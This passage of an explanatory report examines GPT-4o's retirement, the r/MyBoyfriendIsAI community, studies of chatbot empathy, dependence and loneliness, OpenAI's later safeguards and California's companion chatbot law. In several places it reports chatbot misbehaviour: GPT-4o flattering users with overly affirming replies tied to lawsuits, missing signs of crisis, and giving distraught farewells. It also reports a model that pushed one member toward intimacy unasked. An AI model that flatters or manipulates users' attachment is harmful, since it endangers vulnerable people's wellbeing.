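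Wu also found that in 46% of posts with a demand, the writer wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42%, the writer wanted access to GPT-4o, and in 21%, the writer objected to changes in how the model behaved, such as the autumn switching. These figures are provisional. Wu has so far checked only 200 posts for how well the reasons were sorted, with fairly good agreement, and has not yet checked the demands in the same way.

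Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai also found few accounts of people moving elsewhere, and suggests that those who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o could not move it to another model. A simpler explanation is that someone who has settled into using Gemini has little reason to post under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o.

### Were the later models less empathic?

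Campaigners often complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, March 2026) tested this claim. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten messages. The researchers ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several measures.

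| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, unlike those in the other two measures. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that someone was in danger but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. The largest gap came in a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Early in that conversation, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

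Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misread a change in safety behaviour as a loss of empathy, but their study doesn't really establish this. They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, rather than the main GPT-5 models that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. The first author's company built the scoring system, and the researchers have not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. All three models also scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room to detect a difference.

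The test conversations also differed from the ones members had. The models received a short, neutral instruction to be warm and supportive, with no persona, saved memories or shared history. Under those conditions, GPT-4o scored 9.91 out of 10 for keeping appropriate boundaries between AI and human, whereas members knew it as a husband or boyfriend. A member who missed its sense of humour or its long, affectionate replies could be right that something had been lost, even if the empathy score stayed the same. The results on crises are harder to dismiss, and they bear on whether OpenAI should have kept the model.

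### How to end a model

OpenAI's January announcement did not give safety as a reason for withdrawing GPT-4o, though it is the better argument for doing so. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, the company had admitted, in a passage quoted by Willison, that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) lists eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Its AI-generated summary also presents the retirement as a response to these harms, but OpenAI did not say that.

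Users' love for a model is a weak reason to keep it running if it flatters people and misses signs of crisis. Naito worries that attachment makes such a model harder to withdraw the longer it stays available, and the events of August support his concern.

The critics mostly object to how OpenAI did it. Altman had promised plenty of notice, but OpenAI gave 15 days. There was no obvious need to hurry unless the company thought GPT-4o too dangerous to keep, and in that case it is hard to see why it sold access to it for another six months. Platformer had argued in August for at least several months' notice, except where a model might cause catastrophic harm. Even Daring Fireball, which is unsympathetic to people attached to chatbots, said that paying customers could reasonably expect some warning, though not permanent access to old models. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School,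 told The Guardian that companies owe continuity to people who use their chatbots for emotional support.

Researchers have suggested better ways to retire a model. Naito proposes gradual rollouts, a clear schedule, and a short period when both the old and new models are available. Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to the new model.

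Poonsiriwong and colleagues want companies to design how these relationships end. Their four principles are to give people closure, help them move on, treat role-play as practice for human relationships, and direct people towards other humans. In their mock-ups, the companion appears as a cloud, tells the user that the connection has a beginning, a middle and an end, and reviews what the user has learned from it. They present these as illustrations and report no trial with users. Many members would probably find it patronising to hear that their marriage had been practice. But a farewell that nobody has designed can also go badly. The person who cancelled after trying GPT-5.2 had first said goodbye on GPT-4o, and its replies sounded so distraught that they made the parting worse.

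These proposals conflict. Lai thinks people suffer less if they can keep something of the companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think people keep trying to undo a loss that looks reversible. Paying users had GPT-4o alongside its replacements for about six months, but they had no end date until the last 15 days, so this was a poor test of a planned overlap. Telling people the end date in advance doesn't prevent mourning either. Anthropic shut off three Claude 3 models in the summer of 2025, two months after announcing it would, and about 200 people held a funeral for them in a San Francisco warehouse.

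## Do these relationships, and the community around them, help or harm members?

Members can cite the grief over GPT-4o as evidence that the bond mattered, and critics can cite it as evidence that the bond left people vulnerable. But grief is weak evidence of whether a relationship was good for someone while it lasted, which is what most of the dispute is about.

### The members' case

Members say nobody has fooled them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote one who regularly questions their companion about the code and probabilities behind its replies. The member says this keeps them grounded and, to their surprise, has strengthened their feelings.

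Many members say their companion steadies them. One has a psychiatric condition that makes them search every conversation with a person for threats. They wrote that talking to their companion lets their mind rest and leaves them more energy for their human friends. Another was cutting down on alcohol with a companion's help. Others say a companion will never abuse them or take their money. For someone who has experienced either, the realistic alternative to a companion may be having nobody, at least for a while.

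Other members don't think they have a problem to solve. They have jobs, families and friends, and they regard a companion as different from a human partner, not a poor copy of one. A retired man wrote that he was having a blast and could do as he pleased. His argument, perhaps the hardest to answer, is that adults may spend their evenings and affection as they like, and that outsiders who object need to show harm, not just oddness.

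Such testimony can't show that the companion caused the improvement, and some of it is negative. One member noticed that they could predict what their companion would say next and that its endearments had begun to sound hollow. Another had felt ashamed and empty from the start.

### The critics' case

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, has studied people's relationships with computers for five decades. The argument of her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy: Who We Become When We Talk to Machines*, doesn't depend on members being naive.

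Turkle had tried the technology on herself. Her research associate gave ChatGPT Turkle's memoir and told it to play Turkle's mother, who died in 1968. The replies were sentimental and full of clichés, and Turkle knew that nobody was there. Yet she could not look away and kept asking it intimate questions, as So (2026) recounts in *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives*. If someone with her training reacted like that, members may be less protected than they think by knowing that a companion is software.

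The MIT data on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI fit both accounts. The researchers' classifier labeled 42.2% of posts as treating the companion as fairly humanlike, with a strong suspension of disbelief, and 1.3% as treating it as fully human. So hardly anyone seems to mistake the companion for a person, but many set aside their knowledge that it isn't one.

Turkle's main objection is that an AI companion needs nothing. Her university department's page about her book *Artificial Intimacy* (MIT STS) warns that such relationships give people no practice in getting along with others. Cooperman (2026), in an essay named after the book, quotes her line that chatbots provide "mirrors rather than relationships". Cooperman adds that friends have tiresome needs, and that people become close by dealing with those needs.

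Turkle also thinks that AI companions change what people expect of each other. She told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people start to judge human company "by what the chatbot can deliver". MIT News' *Is It a Relationship if No One's on the Other Side?* quotes a similar podcast remark, that people grow disappointed with others who don't behave like chatbots. At least one member of the subreddit fits this description fairly well. She compared choosing an AI over a human partner to choosing a steak over an old hot dog. But a person whose partners have treated them badly may be right to expect more.

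In an interview titled *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026), Turkle accused the technology industry of making loneliness worse and then selling a cure for it, while public funding for therapy and social work disappears. She said a user can have a wonderful conversation with ChatGPT, but "there is nobody there who cares about you".

Much of the evidence that Cooperman takes from the book concerns children, such as an eight-year-old boy who thinks of ChatGPT and his grandparents in China as the same kind of thing because he reaches them all by phone. A child who practises on chatbots may never learn to deal with people. The subreddit admits only adults, and nearly all of them learned to do so long before they had a chatbot. Their social skills may fade through disuse, but that is a separate claim that needs evidence from adults. The MIT study has too few posts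 on the subject to settle the question.

### Does use cause dependence or loneliness?

The main experiment on this question is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal topic each day, or anything the person liked). Participants were 40 years old on average, about half were women, and each received $100 for finishing, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

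On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

The assigned conditions made small differences. People assigned personal topics ended a little lonelier than people who talked about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, though this advantage shrank with heavier use. Personal conversation is the condition closest to having a companion, but its mixed results don't strongly support either side.

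The trial's better-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. Of these outcomes, emotional dependence had the strongest link with daily use. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reproduces part of a New York Times article, describes the trial together with a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, and their conversations sometimes included pet names and talk of AI consciousness.

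However, participants chose how long they talked, so the finding about heavy use is a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial. Heavy use may well do harm, but this trial can't establish that. Someone whose best friend moved away in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The two research questions that the team registered in advance were about voice and topic, not time.

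The evidence is better for short-term relief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session than before it. On four of the seven days, they were also clearly less lonely than a control group. Loneliness gradually fell in both groups, so the chatbot didn't cause some of the improvement over the week. A member who says a companion comforted them last night is probably right, but a week-long study can't show the effects of a year of use. The 2026 CHI study of social media posts found signs of both benefit and distress.

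#### How far this applies to members

The trial's participants were not much like the members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Most (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Ayrin's 56 hours in one week come to eight hours a day, about 17 times the heaviest user's average. A trend from the trial can't safely be extended that far, because the effects might grow with use or level off.

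A few of the trial's results concern people more like the community's members. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end. So were people who came to see it as a friend, and they also socialised less. These results favour the critics, though the researchers present them as leads for later studies. A result in the members' favour is that, among people who were already fairly dependent after the first week, those given personal topics to discuss ended less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

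The trial's dependence questionnaire measured distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Most people in love would score highly on such questions about their partner, so members could fairly reply that the questionnaire partly measures attachment. It is more worrying if a companion crowds out the rest of someone's life, so the drop in socialising among heavy users matters more than their dependence scores.

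#### OpenAI's own estimate

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users were strongly attached to ChatGPT, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, over 40 times the subreddit's membership that month. Most of these people have therefore probably never posted there.

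OpenAI decided what counted as heightened attachment and could see only the conversations. These may show that someone is attached to ChatGPT, but they don't reliably show whether that person has stopped seeing friends. The figure also doesn't apply to the forum's members, who belong to it largely because they are attached.

Looser definitions give much larger numbers. MIT STS states that nearly a third of American adults rely on AI for companionship and emotional support. A podcast from Northwestern University's Ryan Institute cites a Pew survey that puts the share who use chatbots for advice or emotional support at about 10%. These definitions cover much more than romance, so neither number is much use for estimating how many people have romantic AI companions.

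### Does the forum support people or shield them from doubt?

In the MIT sample, 28.5% of posts seek validation for the writer's relationship, 18.6% offer support to other members, and 11.4% argue for wider acceptance of AI companionship. About 29 posts, or 1.9%, warn about risks.

Critics could call that an echo chamber. Defenders could reply that people come to a support forum for support, and that members hear the warnings everywhere else. About 2% of posts describe damage to the writer's relationships with family or friends, in some cases because relatives reacted with horror when they learned about the companion. One member found the subreddit through a hateful post about it elsewhere and was relieved to discover other people like them.

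The figures probably exaggerate the imbalance. The MIT sample leaves out comments, where a member worried about someone would normally say so, and few unwelcome warnings would get enough votes to be included. But the ban on debating sentience excludes one kind of doubt entirely, and members who have faced so much harassment may struggle to tell a concerned critic from a troll.

Reassurance also suits some members better than others. Telling someone with a busy life that their companion is nothing to be ashamed of is harmless and probably kind. But one member was relying on a companion to get through suicidal thoughts and had lost the people they last confided in. They wondered whether they had come looking for an echo chamber, but asked where else they could speak without people judging them first. The forum was surely better for that person than silence, but strangers on Reddit can't replace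 a crisis service, and their agreement could make it easier to put off finding one.

The best argument for the community is that it consists of people, who have moods and needs, disagree, and notice when someone disappears. Turkle says a companion can't offer this. Members write guides for newcomers and comfort each other after updates, and moderators run weekly picture threads and encourage members to compliment each other's work. Ayrin's friends from the group eventually took the place of her companion. For members like her, an AI relationship led to more human contact, contrary to what critics would predict.

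But hers is one case, and no one knows how many members make close friends there. Such friendships could also make it harder to give up a companion, because leaving it may feel like leaving the group if all of a member's friends have one, although Ayrin kept her friends. Whether the forum helps someone therefore depends partly on whether they go there to talk to other members or mainly to be reassured that they don't need to talk to anyone else.

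### Who is responsible?

Adults can choose these relationships without agreeing to every change a company later makes to their companion. One member described a model that suddenly became much more flirtatious and pushed for intimacy without their asking. In the MIT sample, 2.3% of posts express concern about emotional manipulation by companies. Members also worry about advertisements in their companions' replies and rising subscription prices. One had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to their companion. In the Toronto study, Lee and colleagues found that people with companions considered the companies' changes more disruptive than community norms, their social circles or public opinion.

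These accounts support a modest version of the argument about profit. A company that can change a partner's personality and price has a good deal of power over an attached customer. It is less clear that OpenAI wants to exploit romance in particular. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs more to serve the longer they talk, these relationships bring bad publicity, and OpenAI withdrew the model that many of these customers loved. But the Times found that OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to bring people back every day, which suggests an interest in attachment more generally. Apps that sell only companionship have an even stronger incentive to encourage attachment.

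#### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI now treats emotional reliance as a safety risk and trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it consulted more than 170 mental health experts and cut undesirable replies by 65–80%. That figure measures whether replies met OpenAI's standards, not whether users were better off. Members may benefit from a companion that encourages them to call a friend, but they may feel rejected if it abruptly turns into a cautious assistant, as members did that autumn.

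OpenAI went further for teenagers in August 2026, when it introduced a version of ChatGPT for under-18s that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). Parents of teenagers who died have sued chatbot companies, and a court has coordinated several mental health cases over ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*.

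In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that the teen version proves OpenAI could switch off features such as romance for adults too, but keeps them because they make money. OpenAI does have that choice, but many adults want a warm chatbot, and a limit that protects a 15-year-old might insult a 45-year-old without helping them. Switching off romance for everyone would also put every member through another loss like that of GPT-4o. OpenAI could instead give adults control over these features and tell them before it changes anything.

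In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow mature content for adults who verified their age. Lee and colleagues write that the company abandoned this "adult mode" in March 2026, partly because of concerns about over-attachment and its power over intimate conversations. But Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, a Brazilian newspaper article from September 2026, describes the idea as still under study, with no launch date. Either way, the existing restrictions still applied to adults that month.

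#### What California's law requires

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, including giving humanlike replies, meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses, so the definition appears to include it, though the law doesn't name any product.

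The version of the law that the legislature passed in 2025 covers adults but does little for them. A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain and publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and, from July 2027, report each year how often it refers users to crisis services. The law requires reminders to take a break every three hours and limits on sexually explicit material only for users the company knows are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

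Most members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would learn nothing from the disclosure. The procedure for suicidal users could matter a great deal to the few who are in danger. But the law doesn't require notice before a company retires a model, and it doesn't stop a company from designing a chatbot to make adults dependent on it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, writing while the bill was before the legislature, wanted regulators to target that kind of design and leave the relationships alone.
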